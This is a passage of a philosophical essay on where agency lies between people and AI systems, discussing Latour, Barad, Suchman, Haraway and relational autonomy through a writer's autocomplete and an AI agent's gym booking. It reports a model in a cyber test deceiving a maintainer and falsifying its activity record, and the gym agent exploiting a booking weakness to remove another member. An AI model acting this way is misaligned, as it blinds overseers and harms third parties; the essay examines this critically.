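In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä examine where an agent's values came from. They grant that engineers might one day give a robot every capacity that moral agency seems to require, including emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. But they use a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele to argue that the robot might still not be responsible.

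In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Beth is equally talented but has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. On reflection, Beth now fully endorses her new way of life, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. He considers Beth's values compelled because she cannot get rid of them through any voluntary steps and did not arrange to be in that position.

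Mele extends this to values that an agent has from the start, as if a devil had created someone with them already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in that situation. A robot may learn a great deal, but it can't learn at all without some goal, such as a reward to maximise, which its engineers have to supply.

People do not choose their starting point either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that what matters is how something outside an agent determines its character, and they describe a soldier's son who is raised to kill but later rejects almost everything his father taught him. But they also say that compulsion need not come from an agent. A child's aversion to pain comes from evolution, guides what she learns and usually lasts all her life. If this does not disqualify her, it is unclear why an engineered reward should disqualify a robot. How much of its character the robot could later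 revise seems to matter more than who put it there. Current language models do poorly on that test too, because they cannot retrain themselves during a conversation.

In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) apply this reasoning to mixed groups. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, because a small share of responsibility is still responsibility. They direct this argument against Hanson and against Christian Neuhäuser, who holds that an artificial agent could carry some responsibility as a fairly independent part of a hybrid.

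The claim is about who is answerable for an action and doesn't settle whose action it is. If Ann and the altered Beth write a paper together, we might excuse Beth for neglecting her friends to finish it, but she is still its co-author.

List would also assess a mixed group differently. He asks whether it can make and act on moral judgements, whether it has the information it needs, and whether it controls what it does. He accepts that an organisation may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can. By this standard, the human might supply what the machine lacks, if she knows what the machine is doing in time to affect it. Working with AI can make that harder as well as easier. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue that AI can widen what a person can do as an agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility.

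### Nyholm's supervised collaboration

Nyholm (2017) takes a middle position in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He attributes fairly sophisticated agency to automated cars and military robots but denies that they act on their own. People start, supervise and manage them, so he thinks we should understand their agency as part of a collaboration in which the humans have authority. This describes many ordinary arrangements better than a partnership of equals does. For example, a passenger in an automated car chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop.

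It is less clear that this is collaboration. If the car cannot share the aim of getting its passenger home, she may only be using it, as she would use a lift. Nyholm's point about authority would still hold, but the passenger would be the only agent, using a very capable instrument, and there would be no joint agent.

His account also depends on how much supervision actually takes place. Bird started the errand and learned about the removal afterwards, which is management of a kind but came too late to help the other member. Supervisors also need accurate information. Fourie cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a cyber-security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model invented several identities, tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A supervisor who relied on the altered record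 would have had formal authority over the model but little idea of what it was doing.

### Overlapping sets of policies

Solé and colleagues try to say more formally when a human and an AI system make up a hybrid. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the state of the system and its surroundings, and each agent has a set of policies that it can follow. A hybrid exists where the two sets overlap, and it lasts as long as the two keep coordinating. If *H* is the human's set and *M* is the machine's, the first condition is that they have at least one policy in common:

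$$H\cap M\neq\varnothing$$

In one version of this view, hybrids fall into three classes. In an instrumental hybrid, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the human makes the decisions and the machine is a tool. A co-operative hybrid, such as a person working with a language model as a collaborator, lasts only while both sides' goals and behaviour remain compatible. In an integrated hybrid, the person and the machine are so closely connected that both take part in perceiving and deciding. This can work well if the person keeps control over the exchange. If she loses control, for example because she is isolated and attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees with her, the exchange can amplify her mistakes.

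The classes are useful descriptions, but the definition gives no threshold for how much policies must overlap and no test for coordination. Two strangers who drive on the same side of the road have overlapping policies, and they coordinate when they meet at a junction, but they are hardly a single agent. It is also unclear how finely to describe a policy. "Get a better place on the list" belonged to both Bird's set of policies and the program's, whereas "remove the person in first place" apparently belonged only to the program's. The hybrid therefore moved Bird up under the broad description, but under the narrow one the program acted outside the hybrid.

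A more basic difficulty is that an overlap contains only what was already in both sets, while hybrid agency is supposed to produce something neither side would have produced alone. Shared policies may be necessary, since people who can agree on nothing will not work together for long, but they do not explain where the new result comes from.

The paper does contain a measure of agency, though it defines it for a single system:

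$$A=\left|\frac{\delta J}{\delta\pi}\right|$$

Here *π* is the system's policy, and *J* adds up, over a chosen period, how far from breaking down we can expect the system to stay. Agency, *A*, is how strongly that total depends on the policy, or roughly how much the system's own choices matter to its survival. To apply this to the writer and her model, we would have to know what it means for the pair to survive. They stop working together when she finishes the essay, and this harms neither of them.

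### Whether the boundary disappears

If Bird and his program were one agent, the line between them would be like the line between two departments of a firm. We could say that the pair removed the other member, which would settle who owned the action, but we would then have to say where the pair ends. Anthropic's model did much of the work, OpenClaw connected it to the account, and the removal depended on a weakness in the gym's booking system. By Hanson's rule, all of these belong to the subject that acted. Hanson lets us ignore whatever makes little difference, but this doesn't settle the boundary, because how much difference something makes depends on what we are trying to explain, as it did with the blind man's stick. A group with the kind of decision structure French describes can avoid this problem because its own rules can state who belongs to it, but few people have such rules with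 their software.

Treating a human and a machine as one agent also leaves open which of them did what. When a firm causes harm, List still asks who carried out the decision, who authorised it and who designed the procedure. Similarly, the member who lost her place would not be satisfied to hear that "Bird and his program" had removed her, because she would want to know which of them had thought of it.

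Hanson suggests a more radical possibility when he describes extended agencies as verbs more than nouns. The student and the catalogue form one subject during the search, then separate and become parts of other subjects. In that case, there may be no lasting subject, single or joint, to draw a boundary around.

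## The view that agency lies in relations, not in separate things

Relational accounts hold that the capacity to act belongs to arrangements of people and things, and that what happens within an arrangement produces the line between a person and a machine. On these accounts, Hanson's example assumes too much by treating the student and the library catalogue as separate things before and after the search. It would also make no sense to ask how much of the agency was Bird's and how much was his program's, because the agency would belong to the arrangement that included both.

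The relational view differs from the claim that people only treat machines as agents. Brey (2005) contrasts realists, who think artefacts have properties and perhaps agency of their own, with social constructivists, who think any agency in an artefact comes from how people interpret and use it. Both assume that we can separate the social from the technical. The sociologist Bruno Latour and others rejected that assumption in actor-network theory. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman reject it too, but Latour, Barad and Suchman disagree about what exists before a person and a machine meet.

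### Latour's gun

Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, starts from two slogans. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people. On the first view, carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. On the second, the gun only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway. Latour thinks both sides go wrong by starting with a person and a gun whose characters are already fixed. He describes what happens between them in steps:

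1. An angry man wants revenge. Latour calls him Agent 1.
2. Something interrupts him. Perhaps he is not strong enough to hurt his enemy with his bare hands.
3. He makes a detour and picks up a gun, which is Agent 2. Latour thinks it does not matter whether we say that the man enlists the gun or that the gun enlists him.
4. The two combine into a third agent, the man with the gun, which may not pursue the goal the man began with.

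The NRA is right that the gun was only a tool if the third agent returns to the man's original goal, and the campaigners are right if it shifts towards what the gun was built for. Latour thinks the third agent more often takes on a new goal that matches neither. For example, the man only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill.

Latour calls this shift "translation" and holds that it changes both the man and the gun. The man is different with a gun in his hand, and a sporting gun becomes a weapon when he aims it at someone. FutureLearn describes another of Latour's examples, in which a speed bump translates a driver's goal of not endangering people into the goal of protecting the car's suspension.

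Latour also claims that an action belongs to the whole association of people and things that carries it out. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick get the banana together. Similarly, he writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." We can still call one participant the prime mover, but we need the others to explain what happened.

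The accepted sentence fits these steps well. The writer got stuck, turned to the suggestion on her screen and wrote about something she had not planned to mention. Her goal changed when she combined with the model, much as the gunman's did.

Latour's steps fit the gym booking less well. The removal was new, since Bird had not set out to do it, but he never came to want it. The steps do not distinguish a change in what a person wants, as with the gunman, from a change only in what is done, as with Bird, although this difference matters a great deal to whether the act was Bird's.

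### Barad's intra-action

Latour begins with a man and a gun and describes how they change. Barad (2003) denies that things exist separately before they relate. The word "interaction" suggests two things that exist on their own and then meet. Barad replaces it with "intra-action", in which separate things emerge within the relation. A particular physical arrangement separates them by making what Barad calls an "agential cut".

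The idea comes from Barad's reading of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms a pattern of bright and dark bands, as waves would. If physicists modify the apparatus to detect which slit each particle of light goes through, the bands disappear. Light seems to be a wave in one experiment and a particle in the other, a seemingly contradictory result. Bohr's solution was that each experiment describes light together with a particular apparatus, rather than light by itself. Since the two arrangements are different, the results do not conflict.

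Barad applies this well beyond the laboratory. No body, human or otherwise, has a boundary apart from the practices that produce it, so agency cannot be a property of bodies. Barad calls it "an enactment, not something that someone or something has". Boundaries are still not arbitrary in Barad's view, because the cut leaves real marks, like the bands on the screen, and objectivity means being accountable to those marks.

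The writer's word processor gives an everyday example of what a cut might be. While the suggestion is grey, the screen separates her words from the model's. When she accepts it, the text turns black and the separation disappears. If her publisher asks her to declare which passages a machine produced, the form will make a new cut, which may fall elsewhere, such as between whole paragraphs. It is at least plausible that none of these arrangements reveals a single line that was there all along between her words and the model's.

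But the physics gives this wider claim little support. Bohr's interpretation of the experiment is one of several, and physicists who prefer another can predict the same bands. Barad insists that extending Bohr's insight to everyday things is more than an analogy, and that we have no good reason to confine it to laboratories. Even so, applying a claim about photons to writers would require a further argument. The writer's body maintains itself whichever software she uses, so enactivists can point to a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's apparatus.

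Barad's position is much more convincing about roles than about bodies. A person becomes an author only once there is a text, and customs such as signing one's work help determine who counts as an author. Similarly, a person becomes a user only when there is something to use.

If, as Barad argues, things get their boundaries from an apparatus, and the apparatus is itself a thing, something must have given it a boundary too. Barad accepts this, and says that other practices produce the apparatus and that it has no fixed outer edge. Barandiaran and colleagues required agents to set their own boundaries to avoid a similar regress. Barad sees no need to avoid it, because in Barad's view the process has no first step. This is consistent, but it means nobody can settle where Bird ended by tracing the boundary back to its origin.

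### Suchman's photocopier

Suchman asks how people and machines come to count as different on particular occasions, and what follows from that distinction. Her interest began with a photocopier. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the expanded edition of her 1987 book, she explains that she arrived at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as a doctoral student in 1979. The company had launched a large copier with many functions and advertised it with the promise that users only had to press a green button, but customers complained that the machine was too complicated.

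Suchman persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at the centre, and videotaped scientists and engineers there as they tried to use it. They had trouble too. She concluded that the customers had struggled because the machine was unfamiliar, not because they lacked technical sophistication. Anyone who uses an unfamiliar object has to work out what its instructions mean.

Her colleagues then built a computerised help system to coach people through a job. They based it on the theory, common in AI research at the time, that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. The system would work out what the user was trying to do, match this to a stored plan and display the next step. Suchman filmed a second series of attempts with this system, and some eminent computer scientists were among those who struggled.

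To find out why, she compared what each side had access to. In the 1987 book she set out her transcripts in four columns, two for the users and two for the machine. The entries below are invented, but the columns are hers:

| Users: not available to the machine | Users: available to the machine | Machine: available to the users | Machine: the designers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people wonder aloud whether they have put the page in the right way round | One of them presses Start to see what happens | The display shows the next instruction | Pressing Start means that they have finished the previous step |

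The two people press the button as an experiment, but the machine registers only that someone pressed it. It displays a new instruction, which they take as confirmation that the page was in the right way round. Nothing in the machine corresponds to this confirmation. It can detect only actions that change its state, whereas a person standing beside them would hear their doubts and see them hesitate. The users are also at a disadvantage, because they can see the display but not the assumptions behind it.

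People in conversation also misunderstand each other, but they have many ways to notice and correct it. In 2007, Suchman thought her analysis still applied to the latest conversational machines. Language models have since weakened part of it, because they can handle questions that no designer anticipated and can ask what someone meant, which the copier could not do. But a model still responds only to the input it receives. The model in the word processor receives the writer's five words but not her pause or her memories of the town. If Bird's message was ambiguous, a receptionist might have asked what he meant, but his program went ahead without asking.

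The study therefore shows a real difference between the people and the machine. Suchman does not deny such differences, but she no longer asks whether humans and machines are fundamentally alike. She now asks when the categories "human" and "machine" become relevant and how people put them into practice. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she borrows Barad's term "cut" and describes "the interface" as a name for the many cuts through which persons and machines appear as separate. One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, the work of keeping the body alive passes step by step from the patient to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and later it passes back, although the body's physical boundary stays the same.

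The title of Suchman and Thimm (2024) states her position that no machine acts outside relations with humans. This is hard to dispute as a description of existing machines. But it doesn't follow that every machine is equally dependent on humans at every moment. Bird's program, for example, did a good deal while he wasn't watching.

### The gym booking in wider frames

Suchman recommends widening the frame around a "smart" machine to find out what its smooth operation leaves out of view. In the gym case, each frame brings in new participants and hides something else:

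| Frame | Who and what comes into view | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | Bird and his program | That the exchange affected someone who was not part of it |
| The booking | Bird's gym account, the booking software and its weakness, the supplier, the member in first place | Who shaped the program's behaviour |
| The making of the program | Anthropic, which trained the model, and Steinberger, who created OpenClaw | Why people had to compete for places |
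| The gym | Its staff, its booking rules and the small number of places | The work that people elsewhere did to make the program possible |
| The supply chain | The people whose writing went into the model, and those who make the chips and run the data centres | The moment at which someone could have prevented the removal |

The number of participants also changes. Latour observes that an overhead projector hardly exists for an audience while a lecture is going well, but becomes a lens, a bulb and a group of people trying to repair it when it breaks down. Similarly, Bird's fellow members had no reason to think about how the booking software worked until the program got round it.

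Suchman is mainly concerned with work that narrow frames hide. She cites Alexandra Chasin, who argues that a machine presented as saving labour conceals the labour behind it, from programmers to the workers who make its chips. She also cites Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works from a video image. The nurses' part in keeping the equipment and people aligned became more important, but the camera did not show it. If the gym put the removed member back on the list, an employee probably did it, and any account that includes only Bird and an AI leaves that person out.

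The widest frame also has a drawback, because the more people we include, the less Bird's message or the program's choice of method seems to matter. A company could try to avoid blame by saying that society as a whole produced the result. Suchman therefore wants people to widen the frame and also to answer for where they draw the line. Following Barad's earlier work, she argues that we need boundaries to describe anything, and that those who draw them are accountable because boundaries have real consequences.

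Her question about who draws the boundary is useful here. Bird wrote in his title that "my AI agent" hacked the gym, which attributes the hacking to the program. Steinberger drew a line between the model and the harness, and put the behaviour on the model's side. The gym's software probably didn't distinguish Bird from his program, because the program used his account, and anyone who later checked the records might find only a change under Bird's name. If the program had needed its own login, the same removal would appear under a different name, and the gym could have limited what that login was allowed to do. How the gym sets up its accounts therefore affects both what people can find out afterwards and what the program can do.

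### Intention in people and things

Many sociologists thought that Latour had lost something important by describing people and things in the same terms. In a well-known exchange, Collins and Yearley's *Epistemological chicken* (1992) compared their field to a game in which each group takes a more reckless position than the last. They criticized Latour's colleague Michel Callon, who had described scallops in a French bay as if they were negotiating with the biologists who hoped to farm them. They also criticized Latour's work on automatic door-closers. In one essay, Latour discusses a notice about a broken door-closer that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed".

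Collins and Yearley's objection is partly about evidence. A sociologist can ask fishermen what they are trying to do, but not scallops. To report the scallops' side, he has to repeat what biologists say about them or make something up. If he repeats the biologists, he relies on the scientific authority he set out to study, and the talk of negotiation adds nothing to their account. Collins and Yearley also argue that action depends on what people mean by what they do. On that view, a broken door-closer isn't on strike, because striking means refusing to work for a reason.

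Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they did not credit scallops with human intentions. They only refused to decide in advance which differences between people and things would matter. This is a sensible rule for research, because someone who assumes that a speed bump is passive may miss how it affects drivers. But research that follows this rule can still find that people and things differ in ways that matter.

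Latour's example seems to leave a difference between the man and the gun. When the man picks up the gun, he comes to *want* to kill, while the gun only enters a new relation. Latour writes that things can have goals too, or "functions", as engineers prefer to say. But a gun's function is what people made it for, and the gun can't regret having fired. The man can put it down and be horrified by what he had wanted. He can also answer Anscombe's question "Why?", which makes no sense when asked of a gun.

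The objection is weaker against comparing Bird with his program, because the program found a method that Bird had not thought of, which no gun does. A functionalist could say that the program had a goal in the relevant sense. Whether it did depends on what kind of system it is, and treating all participants alike doesn't help us answer that. Suchman's position is stronger than Latour's here, because she wants an account of how people and machines depend on each other that also covers the asymmetries between them, and her copier study describes one of them in detail.

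### When a practice draws the line wrongly

Even if practices make the boundary between human and machine agency, they can get it wrong. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented the Mechanical Turk at the Austrian court. It appeared to be a machine that could beat most people at chess, and for decades audiences treated it as one. They placed the chess on the machine's side of the boundary, but they were mistaken, because a human player was hiding in the cabinet.

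Barad can reply that a cut is a physical arrangement, so an audience's belief does not make one. The cabinet, with its sliding seat and false panels, was one such arrangement, and opening it would have produced another in which the player was visible. That answers the charge that boundaries are whatever people say they are. But Barad also needs to explain why the view with the cabinet open is better than the view with it closed. The natural explanation is that a man was choosing the moves in both cases, and that fact didn't depend on where the audience drew the line.

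Suchman can also judge a boundary by its effects. A shop that advertises automatic checkouts while distant workers watch the cameras deprives those workers of recognition, and perhaps of bargaining power. That is a good reason to object to the advertising, but only if the workers really are doing some of the work. So defenders of the relational view can admit that some practices draw bad boundaries, provided they also admit that facts about who did what limit where a good boundary can go. Those facts were simple in the case of the Turk, because a person hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. There may be fewer such facts about a sentence that an AI system suggested and a writer accepted, and there is no hidden author to find.

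### Hayles's cognitive assemblages

If every participant helps to produce an action, then the electricity supply and the floor of the data centre that houses Bird's program both helped to remove the other gym member. An account this inclusive seems to explain nothing, because the same list of participants would fit almost any other booking that day.

Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, offers a partial defence. He describes actor-network theory as more a method for following how participants build their own world than an alternative theory of society. A method for finding participants doesn't have to rank them by importance. But then it can't settle the question of ownership either. Latour does say that a gun changes its holder more or less depending on the "weight" of the holder's other associations, but he gives no way to measure that weight.

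The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles keeps the idea of a mixed arrangement but distinguishes the parts that are capable of cognition from those that aren't. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This doesn't require consciousness, so her cognizers include animals, plants and many computer systems as well as people. A glacier or a tsunami may have far more power than any of them, but it can't take in information and select one response over another. Selecting, in her sense, doesn't require free will, so a plant does it when it turns its leaves towards the light.

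A cognitive assemblage is an arrangement in which information flows between cognizers and their selections direct what happens next. One of N. Katherine Hayles's examples is the Los Angeles traffic control system. Sensors in the road detect cars, computers adjust the signals, human operators watch for problems and intervene, and drivers respond to the lights. The concrete is as necessary as the computers, but a traffic jam can usually be explained by how someone or something interpreted information and responded to it.

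This deals fairly well with the floor and the electricity supply, which were necessary for the removal but selected nothing. The frames in the gym case contain several points at which a different selection might have saved the other member's place: Bird's choice of words, the program's choice of method, the developers' choices about how to train and connect the model, and the gym's choice of booking rules. Hayles's line also separates Latour's gun from the man who holds it, as Collins and Yearley would want.

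Hayles's line is hard to draw in borderline cases. A thermostat switches the heating on or off in response to the temperature, and it is unclear whether this is a very simple interpretation or none at all. Enactivists would go further and say that not even a language model interprets anything, since they think its text has meaning only for people. Hayles's definition does not refute them, because it already assumes that a technical system can connect information with meaning. If the enactivists are right, most of the machines in the Los Angeles system, like the concrete, do not interpret information.

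Her account also does little to distinguish Bird from his program. Each read a message from the other and selected a response, so both count as cognizers and belong with the things that interpret rather than the things that do not.

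## The argument that nothing makes itself

Bird and his program may both interpret messages, as Hayles holds, but neither acquired this ability alone. Bird learned English from other people, and the program's English comes from text other people wrote. Donna Haraway, an American theorist who trained as a biologist, thinks everything on earth depends on others in this way. In *Sympoiesis*, a chapter of *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), she writes that "nothing is really autopoietic or self-organizing."

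This seems to threaten the enactive account, which bases agency on self-production. It is also a problem for anyone who contrasts a machine made by others with a human who is the independent source of what she does.

### Dempster's trees and forests

Haraway's word for making-with, sympoiesis, comes from Beth Dempster, who proposed it in 1998 as a graduate student in environmental studies. In her 2000 paper *Sympoietic and Autopoietic Systems*, Dempster explains that she needed the word for ecosystems. A biologist can tell where a cell stops by looking for the membrane it produces, but a forest produces no such boundary. Near the treeline it thins into small islands of trees, and an ecologist has to decide whether to count them as forest.

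She contrasts the two kinds of system on many points, including these:

| | Autopoietic, such as a tree | Sympoietic, such as a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Produces its own | Has none of its own, though observers may draw one |
| Organisation | Closed: it takes in water and light but keeps its own pattern | Ajar: newcomers can change the pattern, but only if they suit the place |
| Control | Mostly central | Spread among the parts |
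| Change | Mostly between generations | Continual, and sometimes sudden |
| Lifespan | Ends in death | May have no natural end |

"Ajar" is Dempster's term for something between open and closed. A cactus that arrives in a wet forest dies and the forest goes on as before, but a foreign species that suits the conditions may survive, spread and change how the whole forest works.

Dempster calls both descriptions caricatures and expects real systems to fall somewhere between them. She also thinks that sympoietic systems typically consist of autopoietic ones, as a forest consists of trees and other organisms. So she did not introduce sympoiesis to show that autopoiesis doesn't exist. Haraway's slogan goes further, but she softens it a few pages later. She writes that the two terms emphasise different aspects of complex systems and are not opposed, as long as autopoiesis does not mean self-sufficient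 self-making.

### Cells, termites and squid

Haraway takes most of her biology from Lynn Margulis, who argued that new kinds of cells, organs and species arise mainly through symbiogenesis, in which different organisms live together for a very long time and eventually fuse. The best-known case is the kind of complex cell that makes up animals and plants, which arose when simpler microbes merged. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

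Haraway's favourite example is *Mixotricha paradoxa*, which lives in the gut of an Australian termite. Under a weak microscope it looks like a single cell that swims by beating tiny hairs. An electron microscope reveals five kinds of creature. About 250,000 of the "hairs" are separate bacteria attached to the surface, alongside a similar number of rod-shaped bacteria and about 200 larger ones. Still more bacteria live inside the cell, where one would expect mitochondria. Haraway calls the whole a holobiont, a term for organisms that live together as an assemblage, and declines to count it as one creature, five or several hundred thousand.

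A small Hawaiian squid shows that partners can also shape each other's growth. The adult hunts at night with glowing bacteria in a pouch on its underside, and their light disguises it from the prey below. A young squid develops the structures that house these bacteria only if the right ones infect it in the right place at the right time. The bacteria also produce signals that regulate the adult's daily rhythm.

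People are holobionts too. Žukauskaitė (2022), in *Sympoiesis, Autopoiesis and Immunity*, cites the biologist Scott Gilbert's estimate that only about half the cells in a human body contain a human genome. Humans have some 22,000 genes, and the bacteria in them contribute about eight million more. Without the right microbes, some important immune cells fail to form. In a 2012 article, Gilbert and two co-authors reviewed anatomy, development, physiology, genetics, immunity and evolution, and concluded that "we have never been individuals" by any of these measures.

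The bacterial origin of mitochondria is well established, but few biologists accept Margulis's larger claim that evolution happens mostly through symbiosis and very little through mutation. Haraway herself reports that biologists dispute a proposal that bacteria helped bring about the first multicellular animals. Her argument needs only the premise that living things depend on others to come into being and to survive, which they do because they have parents and need food, so it can stand without these larger claims.

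### From no self-made beings to no distinct agents

Haraway does not set out her argument in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A thing makes itself only if it comes into being and keeps going through its own activity alone.
2. Every living thing comes from others, and develops and survives with their help.
3. Machines depend on others at least as much.
4. Therefore no living thing or machine makes itself.

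The argument is valid, and it is hard to deny that organisms and machines depend on others. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to question the definition of self-making, as defenders of autopoiesis do.

A more radical conclusion would be that there are no distinct agents, so the boundary question has no answer. That conclusion needs a further premise, and Haraway seems to supply one when she writes, "The partners do not precede the relatings." Barad makes a similar claim, that separate things emerge within relations.

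The squid is a poor example of it. The hatchling and the bacteria both exist before the infection. Their relation produces a squid with a working light organ, but it doesn't produce the two partners. Haraway can reply that earlier relations produced the hatchling, and she does say that creatures make each other out of what previous entanglements have left behind. But then her claim is only that nothing exists before *all* relations, and the boundary question concerns a particular one. Other people made the writer who she is before she opened her word processor, and we can still ask what she and the model each did after that.

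A being also doesn't have to make itself to be distinct from its makers. A woman may get her genes, language and confidence from her parents, but when she signs a lease, her parents haven't signed it.

Some of Haraway's own evidence counts in favour of distinct agents. The squid controls the number of bacteria in its pouch and excludes the kinds it doesn't need. The bacteria helped to form the organ it uses to do this, but the squid still regulates its interactions with them, as the enactive condition of interactional asymmetry requires.

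The human immune system is similar. Žukauskaitė points out that immunologists oversimplified when they used to say that it tolerates the self and attacks everything else. Cells from a foetus can remain in the mother's body long after birth without provoking an attack, while in autoimmune disease the body attacks its own tissue. So the line between self and other changes during a lifetime and does not always coincide with a genome. Yet the body still treats some cells as its own and others as intruders, which it could not do if there were no difference between self and other.

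Haraway describes Margulis's organisms as having "good-enough quasi-individuality to get through the day", and the biology roughly supports this. No organism is self-made, and many have unclear boundaries, but a squid or a person can still be a distinct agent.

### What self-production meant

Maturana and Varela thought that a cell needs its surroundings to live. Žukauskaitė explains that they distinguished a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, its actual parts and their arrangement. A cell's structure changes all the time as it exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings. The cell counts as closed only because its organisation stays the same throughout. Maturana and Varela called the continuing fit between a system and its environment "structural coupling". Dempster likewise describes autopoietic systems as self-governing but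 not independent.

Autopoiesis is still often misread. In *#NewMacy Studio in Sympoiesis*, Westermann, Bardakos and colleagues describe how writers outside biology borrowed the word without the idea of structural coupling, and ended up with a self that loops endlessly through itself, cut off from the world. They see sympoiesis as a remedy for this misuse. Haraway objects a little more broadly in *Tentacular Thinking* (2016), another chapter of the same book. She accepts that autopoietic systems are not closed but still considers them poor models for worlds in which creatures live and die together.

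The enactive argument about machines still holds if self-production never meant independence from the environment. Bacteria and language models both rely on their surroundings, but only bacteria use what they take in to rebuild themselves.

Haraway's examples do raise one difficulty for enactivists. In *Mixotricha*, the processes that sustain each other may run through several kinds of organism, so the enactive test for where an agent ends could pick out the whole assemblage instead of the cell at its centre. The writer and her model are a clearer case, because each would continue to exist without the other, so they are not a holobiont in the strict sense.

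### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers reached a similar conclusion about people without relying on biology. They were reacting to an ideal of the autonomous person as someone who needs nobody. Anyone who raises children or depends on a carer falls short of that ideal, but it is hard to see why that would mean she does not run her own life.

*Relational autonomy* (Mackenzie and Stoljar, 2000) is the standard collection on the subject. Baumann (2008) quotes Mackenzie and Stoljar as saying that relational accounts share the conviction that social relationships form people's identities, and that race, class, gender and ethnicity shape those identities. The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates two claims that "relational" can express. One is that a person can govern herself without being self-sufficient. The other is that people are not isolated atoms, because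 their social and historical circumstances help make them who they are.

The radical reading of Haraway abolishes the individual, but neither of these claims does. Relational theorists still hold that a person can govern her own life, and they ask which relationships help her do so. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes their aim as distinguishing social conditions that support agency from those that hinder it. For example, a teacher who encourages a shy pupil to argue back and a husband who mocks his wife's every opinion both shape another person, but with opposite effects on her ability to decide for herself.

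Relational theorists disagree about how to tell the difference. In *Relational autonomy*, a later chapter that shares the collection's title, Mackenzie outlines a debate between procedural and substantive theories. On a procedural theory, someone's autonomy depends on how she came to want what she wants, and in particular on whether she reflected on it. A substantive theory adds requirements about what she values or how she regards herself. The American philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who always defers to her husband and is proud of it. If she has thought this over and still approves, she may have to count as autonomous on a procedural theory. She can still lack autonomy on a substantive theory, because she does not think her own wishes matter.

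The same disagreement could arise over the writer. Suppose that after a year of accepting suggestions, she believes the model's phrasing is always better than hers. She reads each suggestion and sincerely approves of it, so she passes the test of endorsement. A substantive theorist might still worry that she no longer trusts her own judgement. The theorist would ask whether relying on the model leaves her better able to write without it, as a good editor's comments may. Dependence is not itself the problem on this approach, since she also depends on dictionaries, friends and an editor.

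### Autonomous machines and the absence of interference

*Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics* (Moffat, 2023) applies this work to machines. Engineers often call a system autonomous to the extent that it runs without human intervention. Moffat calls this "negative autonomy" and connects it with two older ideas: the liberal view that people are free when nobody interferes with them, and Immanuel Kant's view that people act autonomously when they follow rules they give themselves.

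Moffat objects that no machine meets the standard. Keeping a system free from interference takes a lot of work, since people have to monitor it, modify it and update the other systems it relies on. Bird's program ran unattended for a while, but only because a company was running the model and he had given the program his account. If "autonomous" means that nobody else is involved, the program wasn't autonomous.

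But freedom from interference is different from giving oneself rules. In Kant's view, a man who satisfies every craving while nobody stops him isn't autonomous, because his cravings govern him. A prisoner who keeps a promise on principle may be autonomous even though guards interfere with him all day. Bird's program was fairly free from interference during the errand. Enactivists and functionalists dispute whether it had any rule of its own, and the maintenance work doesn't settle the dispute, since people also need food, medicine and sleep, and nobody concludes from this that they can't give themselves rules.

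Moffat also claims that there is no clear point at which human beings end and technologies begin. Relational autonomy does not require this to be true. Mackenzie and Stoljar write about people, who can govern themselves, and claim that this ability depends on relationships. Depending on relationships does not give a thing that ability. A toaster depends on a factory, a power station and a user, and it is not autonomous in any sense. So relational autonomy provides a good reason not to call a machine autonomous merely because people leave it alone, but no reason to call it autonomous because it has many connections to people and other things.

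Moffat admits that his approach may make "too much mess" by connecting everything to everything. He mentions that when the researcher Kate Crawford and a colleague tried to map everything behind a single Amazon Echo speaker, the task was far more complicated than they had expected. He also concedes that some engineering probably requires treating systems as separate units. This is true of the gym, which can't limit what a program does on its booking system without first identifying the program's requests.

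### What the name "AI" leaves out

People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous, useful or overrated usually agree that it is a thing. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how this came about. She uses the philosopher of science Helen Verran's phrase "hardening of the categories" for the way a loose grouping comes to seem solid. According to Downes, who quotes her article, Suchman instead defines "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large data sets. She thinks the term's "strategic vagueness" benefits its promoters, because people who are unsure what it refers to tend to assume that somebody else knows.

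The term may have served this purpose from the beginning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for the varied problems they wanted to work on at a 1956 summer project. The name had to appeal to funders and set their work apart from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that also influenced Bateson. She therefore calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term even in its first use.

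Suchman's criticism applies better to the field of AI than to individual systems. The word "sport" is also vague and commercially useful, but a particular tennis match is still a definite event. Similarly, "AI" may not name one thing, but Bird's program, running on a certain day with a certain account, was definite enough for us to ask what it did. The criticism does show that "the AI did it" leaves out many people.

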